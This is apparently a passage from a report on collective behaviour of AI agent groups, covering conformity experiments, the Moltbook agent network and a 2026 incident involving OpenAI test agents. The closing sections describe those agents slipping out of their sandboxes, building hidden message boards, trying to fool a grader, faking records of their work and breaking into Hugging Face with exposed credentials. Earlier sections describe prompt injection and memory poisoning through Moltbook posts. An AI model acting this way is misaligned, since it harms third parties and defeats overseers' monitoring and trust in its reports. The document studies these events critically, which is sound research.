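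The two extremes aren't perfectly comparable, because the group with the lowest figure had 48 members with a memory of three games, while the others had 24 members and a memory of five. The results are good evidence that such groups have critical levels, but they don't provide a general number that a forecaster could apply to the next model.

### How group size affects agreement

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) report in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* that larger groups of agents can lose the ability to agree. They repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it which of two meaningless labels each of the other agents currently supported, and asked which it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and no reason to prefer either label.

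The answers of nearly every model followed the same curve:

chance of choosing the first option = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is the first option's lead (0.2 if the split is 60 to 40) and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for atoms lining up in a magnet.

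The critical value of β is 1. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40. If β is 0.5, each agent chooses the majority's option 55% of the time, so the lead shrinks. If β is 2, each agent chooses it 69% of the time, so the lead grows.

Complete agreement is harder to reach. Even when all the others agree, an agent strays with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents will average less than one stray only if

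β > ½ ln N.

β must be about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000, but it usually falls as the list of opinions gets longer. The critical group size is the size at which β is no longer large enough.

De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required value at 1,000, the largest group they tried. The limit rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. A steady rise in scores could therefore increase the maximum size of a leaderless group from dozens to thousands.

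That trend is a rough guide at best. The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are dated only about a month apart, yet their limits differ by a factor of twelve. All ten models are from 2023 and 2024. The researchers compared the results with a limit of about 200 for informal human groups, but the comparison is loose, because the human figure counts relationships a person can maintain, while each agent received a list of everyone's opinions.

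*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the test on six models with the same prompt. It attributes the limit to perception, proposing that agents in a large group follow the majority less because they register it less clearly. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major loss of accuracy when models counted the entries in longer lists, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. If perception is the problem, a scaffold that reported the totals to each agent might raise the limit suddenly, with no change in the model.

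In a more demanding game, described in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents exchanged messages to settle on a number, though none had a stake in which number it was. These groups also failed to agree reliably, even when every member was honest, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were stalled discussions or timeouts. Including a few agents instructed to disrupt the process lowered the success rate further.

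Larger groups can also be more predictable than small ones. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) returned to the naming game, this time with two words. An agent's memory of up to five games can take 1,365 different forms. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for each one, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run with live models.

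For one pair of words, groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word in 60% of the runs that reached agreement. That share rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100 and practically 100% for groups of 1,000. A few lucky matches at the start can decide the result in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so a slight bias in how agents respond to their experience determines the result.

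Group size could even reverse the result. For another pair of words, single copies of Llama 3.1 leaned towards one word, while groups of six or more leaned towards the other. Testing a single copy would therefore have led to the wrong prediction. The group size at which outcomes became completely predictable ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so no standard test group would be large enough in every case.

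These findings are compatible because the agents have different information. Flint and colleagues point out that agents in the majority experiment see the whole population, while those in the naming game meet one partner at a time. Whether adding agents makes agreement easier or harder depends on what each agent sees.

### Groups that get stuck

A group can also stay with an opinion that its members would not have chosen from an even start. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents pairs of meaningful opinions, about which models already have preferences. They tested nine models on 100 pairs and added a term for the preference to the earlier formula:

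chance of choosing the first option = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

A preference h of 0.1 has the same effect as a ten-point lead. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. A group that starts evenly divided will move to the option it prefers. But if nearly everyone starts with the other option, the formula predicts that more than 96% will keep supporting it. With β still at 2, the group can stay with the option it doesn't prefer only while h is below about 0.27. Above that level it moves to its preferred option from any start, so a small increase in h can shift a group that had seemed firmly settled on the other option.

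The researchers tested this by adding stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removing them. With Gemma 3, an open model from Google, 35 stubborn agents permanently reversed a group's position on how to classify gender, but even 225 had only a temporary effect on opinions about renewable energy versus fossil fuels. The agents had no memory, but each one read the others' current opinions, so past influence could persist through those opinions.

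De Marzo and colleagues say such an attack needs only a small number of agents, but in the gender example the stubborn agents made up 41% of the enlarged group. The researchers use "misalignment" to mean a departure from what the group would have chosen from an even start, which need not be harmful. Still, testing agents for safety one at a time would miss the effect.

### Copies are not a crowd

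In Granovetter's model of a crowd, action spreads because people have different thresholds for joining in. If 100 identical agents each join once five others have acted, nothing happens until something outside the group sets five of them off, and then the other 95 join at once. A population of copies is therefore more likely than a human one to act all together or not at all.

Copies can even act together without communicating. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake. If they err independently, about ten will make it, and there is practically no chance that 100 will. If they are copies of one model in the same situation, either none or all 1,000 may make it. The average is ten in both cases, so a forecast of the average doesn't distinguish them. An observer might also mistake 1,000 identical mistakes for coordination. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language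 Models* (Riedl, 2026) uses information theory to distinguish agents that form a team from agents that run in parallel.

Similarity also limits what a group can add. If n agents estimate the same quantity, and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 agents are worth about ten.

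Differences between members can make a group more capable. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial market in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn virtual money for useful contributions and gradually specialize. On several tasks, groups of weaker agents outperformed a more powerful system working alone. The result supports the idea that connecting agents can add ability, but part of the gain came from the market rules, which have no equivalent in an open forum.

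The convention experiments may exaggerate how uniform a real network would be. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, while agents on a public site may run on different models, with different instructions and memories. Ashery and colleagues leave mixed groups to future work, as do Flint and colleagues.

A network's links also matter only if agents respond to what they receive. Suppose agents have an average of 20 links each, and a message sent along a link has a 4% chance of leading the receiver to act and pass it on. Each agent then has an average of only 0.8 effective links, so chains of messages soon die out. At 6%, the average is 1.2 effective links, and by the formula for S, a message can spread to about 31% of the network. A small rise in responsiveness could therefore allow messages to spread widely without any new links.

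*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that more than 97% of the agents in Moltbook's early reply network belonged to one connected group, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. It is therefore necessary to measure both how widely agents are connected and how often they reply to each other.

### What "More Is Different" establishes

Researchers who study groups of agents often cite Philip Anderson's "More Is Different" (1972), which Wei and colleagues also drew on for emergent abilities. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic physical laws, but he denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out how large collections of particles will behave. New properties appear as systems grow, and scientists need new concepts to describe them. The rigidity of a crystal, for example, is not a property of any one of its atoms.

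If Anderson is right, testing a single agent may not be enough to understand a group. But we can't tell from his argument whether a particular group of agents will acquire a new property, how large the group would have to be, or whether the change would be sudden. Physicists needed measurements and a model of magnets to work out when magnets form, because a general principle about scale would not have been enough.

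A new group property may still be predictable. Flint and colleagues present their results as a case of "more is different", but they calculated those results, including the reversal at six agents, from the recorded choices of single copies. The group's preference could be derived from how a copy responded to each possible history, even though no copy had that preference itself. The calculation was feasible because the game had two words and 1,365 possible memories. They caution that the recorded probabilities apply only to that task, so a forecaster would need new measurements for agents that browse, write code and remember months of work.

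## What happened on Moltbook, and how much of it was new

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million agents within a week. Its agents belonged to thousands of different people, unlike the groups that researchers assemble in a laboratory. Observers disagreed about whether the agents were forming a society or people were using them to stage one. Researchers' measurements have since settled part of that dispute.

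### From a coding agent to a social network

The developer Peter Steinberger turned Claude Code into a general assistant. He called it Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot after trademark trouble with Anthropic, and finally OpenClaw. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, dates its release to the very end of December 2025. Alexander also repeats Steinberger's story that the assistant began answering voice messages before Steinberger had programmed it to.

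A month later, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht bought a small computer and installed OpenClaw on it. He described to his agent a forum like Reddit where only agents could post directly, and they soon had a working prototype, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. By 2 February the site claimed 1.5 million, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026).

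Those registrations are a poor measure of how many agents took part. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each, and owners could freely register more with a simple program. Prothom Alo's *এআই এজেন্টদের ‘মল্টবুক’ কী*, an article in Bengali that credits the BBC, reports one researcher's estimate that about 500,000 accounts came from a single address. A better measure is the number of agents that posted or commented, which *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) puts at 184,909 between 27 January and 6 October. The weekly number peaked at about 124,000 during the launch.

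Wiz could count the owners because Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. The database contained the agents' access keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Anyone who copied an agent's key could post as that agent. Moltbook went offline, cancelled all the keys and reopened on 3 February. Owners then had to reconnect their agents themselves.

Spammers arrived within days. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents then on the site, while a cryptocurrency of the same name went on sale. Li found strong promotional content in 20% of posts before the shutdown and 28% after it. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments up to 5 February, and they posted almost all of theirs on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that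 one person was running all four accounts with a script.

Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to Exame's Portuguese-language article *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). Exame sorted samples of posts by keyword and compared those from the viral phase with those from June to September.

| Share of sampled posts | Viral phase | June to September |
|---|---|---|
| From the ten most active accounts | 6% | 52% |
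| About consciousness and existence | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Mentioning "Crustafarianism", the agents' lobster-themed religion | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| About building and running agents | 15.7% | 27.6% |
| About security and permissions | 6.8% | 13.8% |

By October the site claimed 2.92 million registered agents but listed only 214,000 as verified and linked to a person. It still received about 10,000 new posts a day, although De Marzo and colleagues found that only a few tens of agents a day were becoming active for the first time. A few automated accounts kept the volume up, including one that averaged 410 posts a day. Exame found that the sharpest changes began in June, three months after the sale, and did not attribute them to Meta.

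### How an agent took part

To sign up an agent, its owner told it to read instructions at a web address. The instructions explained how to register through the site's programming interface, which lets other software send commands to the site. The site sent back an access key and a link, and the owner claimed the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X.

After that, the agent could continue without further prompting because OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that regularly wakes the agent. Moltbook's early instructions called for at least four hours between visits, while the current ones recommend a visit every 30 minutes. On each visit, the agent read recent posts, and its language model wrote any reply or new post. The agent then sent the text to the site with a title and the name of a community.

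The agent's posts were shaped by a file describing its personality and another from Moltbook that listed suggested topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today" and "start a discussion about AI/agent life". Moltbook therefore partly prompted the posts about "my human" and about life as an AI. Only about 3% of posts in Li's first dataset closely followed the suggestions, but they received about four times as many upvotes as the others.

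Owners supplied the models and paid to run them, so Moltbook could add agents as easily as an ordinary forum adds accounts. This made the site the kind of cheap final component that can release a capability overhang. Supplying the agents also let owners decide how much to direct them. An owner could leave the content to the agent, give it a topic or dictate the exact words, and the post would look the same on the page.

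### Earlier communities of agents

Programs had been talking to one another in public for years before Moltbook. SubSimulatorGPT2 was a section of Reddit reserved for bots, each trained to imitate the users of a different section. In Generative Agents, a project from Stanford and Google, 25 characters with memories lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Chirper was a site like Twitter for AI accounts, and Project Sid put agents into Minecraft.

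| Community | Began | Agents | Who could add agents | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubSimulatorGPT2 | 2019 | Dozens at first | Its creator | A public forum, but the bots had no memory |
| Generative Agents | 2023 | 25 | Researchers | The agents' memories, for two simulated days |
| Chirper | 2023 | More than 65,000 by 2025 | Any user | A public site, which also ran the agents |
| Project Sid | 2024 | Up to about 1,000 | Researchers | The agents' memories, for the length of a run |
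| Moltbook | 2026 | About 185,000 active in eight months | Any owner of an agent | A public site, with memories on the owners' side |

In 2024 the pseudonymous researcher janus also ran Act I, a mixed group in which bots talked to people and to one another. According to Platformer, the bots once attempted a revolution, backed out and tried to cover up the evidence. Researchers had also built several tools for simulating whole social networks. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists these tools as Moltbook's closest forerunners.

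An AI-only forum was therefore not new, and neither was letting the public add agents. Moltbook's size also had precedents. OASIS, a social-media simulator for research, had run up to a million agents in 2024, and Moltbook's busiest week had less than twice as many agents as Chirper. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) calls Moltbook the largest public, lasting society of agents so far, which seems right, but its figure of more than two million counts registrations.

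Moltbook was new mainly because its agents had work to do elsewhere. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that they also served as personal assistants and coding agents. Alexander described them as "playing themselves". An agent on Moltbook could complain about a program it was really writing, whereas characters in Smallville pretended to have jobs.

A post could therefore have effects outside the site, and the clearest of these were dangers that Smallville had not posed. OpenClaw could read its owner's private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out, so someone could hide a command in a post and trick an agent into leaking that data. The security company Palo Alto Networks explained that the agents' memory made this worse, because an attacker could plant harmless-looking fragments that an agent would store and later combine into instructions.

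### Li's test for human prompting

Li tried to find out which agents were acting on their own by looking at when they posted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person who gives it orders will do so at odd times. Li's measure is the coefficient of variation:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

Suppose the gaps between one agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and the gaps between another's are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Both average four hours, but the first agent has an irregularity of about 0.18 and the second about 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. He published results on 7 February and a revision five days later.

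| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Posts needed to classify an agent | 3 | 5 |
| Agents classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| In between | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the change to a longer period of observation and to leaving out the timing of comments. But the autonomous share also varied within the revised data. It was 9.2% at the peak before the shutdown and 47.9% in the burst after it, so no single figure describes the site.

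The lower threshold probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours but posts at random on only a fraction q of its visits. Its irregularity will be close to √(1 − q). If it posts on a quarter of its visits, its irregularity will be about 0.87, which places it in the middle group under Li's test even though no human has intervened. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. The upper threshold is better because skipped visits alone can't push irregularity above 1.

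The shutdown could make an agent that posts on a regular schedule look human-influenced. If an agent posted every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour outage and ten times after it, that one long gap would raise its irregularity above 1.4, enough to classify it as human-influenced. Li doesn't mention removing the outage when describing the calculation.

The outage was also Li's main check on the method. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that people had brought their own agents back first. But every owner had to reconnect by hand, and an agent that posted both before and after the outage would look irregular for that reason alone. Two other checks failed in the revision. In the first version, irregular agents were more likely to post promotional material and to have owners with no followers.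 With more data, Li found no significant link between timing and either trait. He argues that timing, content and ownership reflect different kinds of human influence. That may be true, but it means the timing test has less support.

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including machine consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, to the first agents that posted about them. None of those agents was clearly autonomous. Chance could explain this, because only 15.3% of the classified agents were autonomous by his test. If each theme had begun with a classified agent chosen at random, there would have been a 37% chance (0.847⁶) that none began with an autonomous one.

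The evidence against the famous posts themselves is stronger. Platformer reports that many of the most popular screenshots were fake, including one of an agent publishing its owner's credit card details. Several posts about private languages seem to have been advertisements for messaging products. However, when Alexander asked his own copy of Claude to take part, it wrote comments much like the rest. He also thought there were too many comments, arriving too fast, for people to have written them all. Machines probably wrote most of the text on Moltbook, but the posts that reached the news were not representative of it.

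### Whether the agents formed a society

Moltbook was full of machine-written text, but the agents had little back-and-forth. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated in about 1% of cases, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks.

De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of the discussions they analysed, which had at least 25 comments, were completely flat. This is compatible with the other study's finding, because the two used different measures and a single nested reply is enough to stop a discussion from being flat. In a discussion of 30 comments, 28 might reply to the post, one to a comment and one to that reply. About 93% of the comments would then be direct replies to the post, but the discussion would be three levels deep, which is the median in the eight-month data.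 Longer discussions on Moltbook grew wider but hardly any deeper.

In other respects the eight-month study found patterns like those of human sites. A few posts attracted most of the comments, and interest in a post faded much as it does on Twitter. But a discussion with ten times as many comments received only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. To get these results, the researchers had to remove posts that spammers had flooded, which were 0.8% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments.

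Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) reached a bleaker conclusion in *Form Without Function*. They studied 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days and found that the social layer "largely fails to emerge". In their data, 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile, and 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. More than 80% of shared links led back to Moltbook's own pages.

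AI agents can produce human-like statistics without forming a society. Unequal attention, for example, is weak evidence of relationships because it can arise even if no agent cares who wrote what. A post near the top of the feed gets more comments, which can keep it near the top. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that a model with this kind of feedback, in which newcomers picked a recent edit at random, reproduced how agents crowded onto a few pages of a public wiki.

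*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) portrays the agents as more social than the other accounts do. The researchers followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. This is harder to reconcile with communities that all discuss the same things. But norms can concern the form of a post as well as its topic, so agents could learn a community's style while ignoring its subject. Agents can also imitate whatever has just received upvotes without forming lasting relationships.

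Holtz left open whether Moltbook was a thin imitation of human behaviour or a different way of socialising. Later evidence favours imitation as the explanation for the agents' conversations and friendships. The evidence on influence is less clear, because agents that never talk to each other twice can still copy each other's posts.

### How observers read it

Andrej Karpathy called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, but the screenshots he was quoting turned out to be fake. His more considered argument did not depend on them. He conceded that the site was a mess and a security nightmare, but pointed out that about 150,000 fairly capable agents, each with its own data, tools and instructions, were sharing one persistent page. He argued that the effects of such networks would be hard to foresee as the agents improved, and urged people to consider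 the direction of change as well as the current state.

Clark made a similar case with his comparison to the Wright brothers. He expected agents to pay one another, post bounties for human work and try to influence new agents on the site. He also expected someone to train future models on the site's records. This is the best argument for Moltbook's importance, but the number of accounts exaggerates the scale. With 88 accounts per owner and many agents running on the same model, the network had much less variety than 150,000 separate minds.

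The economist Alex Tabarrok went further, arguing that very few people had predicted these emergent properties and that superintelligence was arriving as a network rather than a single machine. He pointed out that humans have achieved far more in recent centuries mainly because they became better connected, not because each of them became much cleverer. He added that, for many purposes, it doesn't matter whether agents really want anything if they act as though they do. The analogy with human networks is good, but those networks make people more capable because people answer, correct and build on each other's work. Agents on Moltbook returned about 1% of comments, so they had little chance to do that.

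Other observers found very little of it new. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, had not looked closely but found it "cute and entirely unsurprising". The blogger thezvi was mainly surprised that so much of it was boring. They had good reason to find it familiar, since Anthropic had already reported that two copies of Claude, left to talk freely, drift into discussing cosmic bliss. Both still thought the site mattered. Ball wanted rules for what such agents may do without a person who accepts legal responsibility, and thezvi was glad to have the warning while the agents were still weak.

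The argument that people staged what happened on Moltbook is strong for the posts that became famous but weaker for the site as a whole. The best evidence for it is the fakes, the advertising and the database that let anyone post as any agent. None of this shows that people wrote most of the millions of posts that nobody outside Moltbook read.

### Alexander's forecast

In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, written after Moltbook's first weekend, Alexander asked whether the agents' posts had real causes and real effects, setting aside whether the agents meant what they wrote. For example, is an agent that complains about its work really doing that work, and does an agent whose religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath stop using them?

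By this standard, Alexander judged Moltbook mostly fake, and he blamed the agents' short time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about four hours. A person could invent a religion and write its manifesto in four hours, but could not build a lasting church. The agents founded religions, political movements and a market for hiring people, but most of these projects attracted nobody except their founder, and the market had no participants. Alexander suspected that people were behind most of the exceptions.

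The explanation fits what he saw, but others are possible. An agent might also abandon a project because it keeps no memory of the project between visits, because its owner asked only for something provocative, or because every other agent starts its own instead of joining. A longer time horizon alone wouldn't fix any of these problems.

Alexander estimated that time horizons were doubling every five months, so he thought the fakery might fade gradually, from 95% to 90%, then 80%, and eventually to nothing. But he expected each new possibility to arrive suddenly. Once agents could trade cryptocurrency on their own, for example, tens of thousands would be doing it on hundreds of sites. He thought it more likely, though, that a worried AI company would cut off OpenClaw or retrain its models to stay away.

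The gradual part of the prediction has not held on Moltbook. If a model's time horizon doubles every five months, it would take about 17 months to grow from four hours to 40, a full working week. GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached 40 hours in less than half that time, yet by then Moltbook's active population had fallen by more than nine-tenths and ten accounts were writing half the posts. Its topics had become more practical, but Exame warns that automatic posting doesn't show that agents choose their own subjects. This is an imperfect test, because owners may have connected cheaper models or lost interest.

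The evidence for sudden uptake is mixed. Copies of other websites, shops and a bounty scheme for agents all appeared within Moltbook's first days, but that doesn't show that anyone used them. At least one agent did succeed in a scheme that paid a dollar for a review. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 cryptocurrency addresses on the site, of which 3,529 had confirmed transactions. Money had moved, but we can't tell from the addresses whether agents or their owners moved it.

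The best support for Alexander's expectation of rapid uptake came from outside Moltbook. In June 2026, agents taking a timed test discovered that they could edit a public wiki and used it to pass each other answers, with 505 new names appearing in a single day. This had real effects, even though each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. The wiki kept the information for them. So agents do not always need long time horizons to achieve something together, provided they have a common goal and somewhere to leave notes.

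### How sudden it was

By the strictest definition, Moltbook was probably not a discontinuity. The models behind its agents did not improve when it opened, so only the number of agents in one place could have jumped. From Generative Agents to Project Sid, that number rose from 25 to about 1,000, or 5.3 doublings in roughly 19 months. From Project Sid to Moltbook's busiest week, it doubled another 7 times. That took about 15 months, compared with 25 at the earlier rate, which put Moltbook about ten months ahead of that trend. But two points are a very poor basis for a trend. Including Chirper removes most of the lead, and including OASIS removes all of it.

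Moltbook was arguably a new kind of event, because tens of thousands of agents with real work, private data and different owners had not previously shared a public page. The main overnight change was the agents' exposure to one another and to strangers, which created new risks for their owners. Most of the collective behaviour that people thought they were seeing did not occur, and the weekly population began to fall after the launch.

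Tabarrok thought hardly anyone had foreseen what happened on Moltbook, while Ball and thezvi thought little of it had needed predicting. But thezvi admitted that he had not written down a forecast, and that being unsurprised by each event did not mean he had been confident it would happen.

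## The OpenAI agents that formed their own network in 2026

Less than six months after Moltbook opened, AI agents at OpenAI built a network that no person had set up for them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest, as far as investigators could tell, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

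### What the investigators could see

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' behavior from their messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, 26 August, and traced events back to May.

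OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. They estimate that this covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note.

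The agreement excluded several of the most important questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' motives.

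### From a stray file to a message board

The first message board began by accident. On 8 May, an agent in training needed online files that it could not reach. It tried to get out through Artifactory, the internal service agents used to install software. The attempt failed but left a file there. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem deliberately left a note asking for a missing file. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own, using access that OpenAI had given them for installing software.

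Each of these steps was small. OpenAI later looked for unauthorised communication between agents in one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. This rise would have been visible only to someone who graded incidents by severity.

By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using tips from the board. Agents in an unrelated run also found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no connection between that run and the July attack. Even so, agents were using other people's credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before agents broke into the site. Willison (2026) also reports that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a public store of software, in May.

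People inside OpenAI had several chances to notice the network. An internal team saw an agent using the board in late May, about six weeks before the attack. On 27 June an alert led on-call staff to the board, and they advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. The team that rebuilt Artifactory also erased the board, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. The public did not know about any of these events.

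After the board was erased, OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and within about 20 hours agents had found another way to leave messages. This suggests that the network did not depend on one lucky discovery, although the research model may have picked up the habit of leaving messages during training, while the first board was still in use.

About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about the new board started another. Within three hours of the second board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it, while the earlier board never became popular. This is consistent with Granovetter's model of crowds, in which a tiny difference at the start can decide whether others join. But the more popular board may simply have been easier to find.

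### Joint projects

Agents with impossible tasks had the most reason to look for help. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one the models had solved before. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were probably no more than 6% of the total, and someone who checked a few typical agents could easily have missed them.

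Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test had no check on how a flag was obtained. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to examine their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to fool this nonexistent grader, and the attack on Hugging Face began mainly as a search for clues about how the grader worked.

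The joint projects are the best evidence of a change in kind. Agents with different tasks divided up the work. One with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others.

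Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it had run for a very long time. This is a judgement rather than a measurement. To test it, researchers would have to give a single agent the whole group's budget and compare the results.

Although the agents cooperated, they also duplicated and obstructed one another's work, and some refused to join the attack on ethical grounds. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the reasoning behind them concerned the grader rather than people. But similar fakes could mislead a human reader, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

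### The attack and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it gained access to files on the company's servers, and another agent did the same and posted the method on the board. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

This was the most abrupt change in the sequence, and it didn't require any agent to improve. Most of the agents were copies of one model and faced the same problem, so a visible success gave nearly all of them the same reason to join at the same time.

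By 13 July agents had run commands on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face shut them out that day, but the attack was already fading. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. On 19 July an alert revealed suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems, and a day later the two companies compared the stolen credentials. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident.

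OpenAI disclosed its involvement in the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, but did not publicly describe the message board until a conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For two weeks, outsiders therefore debated the incident without knowing about the message board. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, for example, described a single AI that had gone looking for an answer key.

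Nobody can say whether the attack was a discontinuity in the strict sense, because there is no earlier series of such attacks to extrapolate from. But it seems to have been a new kind of event. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, also believed it was unprecedented, but told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

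### Poor security or a new capability?

Some critics see the incident as an ordinary security failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes OpenAI's monitoring gaps and missed warning signs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace* argued that a properly disconnected test system would have prevented the escape at small to moderate cost, and blamed the company's culture. Martin Alderson, in a commentary quoted by Willison (2026) in *The first known runaway AI agent*, points out that Hugging Face was also an unusually exposed target because it runs strangers' code and models in many places.

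OpenAI's own evidence supports much of this criticism. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the scaffold and instructions used in ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also says that OpenAI's current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring claim is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, and an earlier version might have caught less.

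Poor isolation explains why the agents could reach one another and the outside world, but not why hundreds of agents with different tasks then divided up the work. A less persistent model in the same sandbox might have left a few notes and stopped. Researchers could test this by running older models in a copy of the sandbox.

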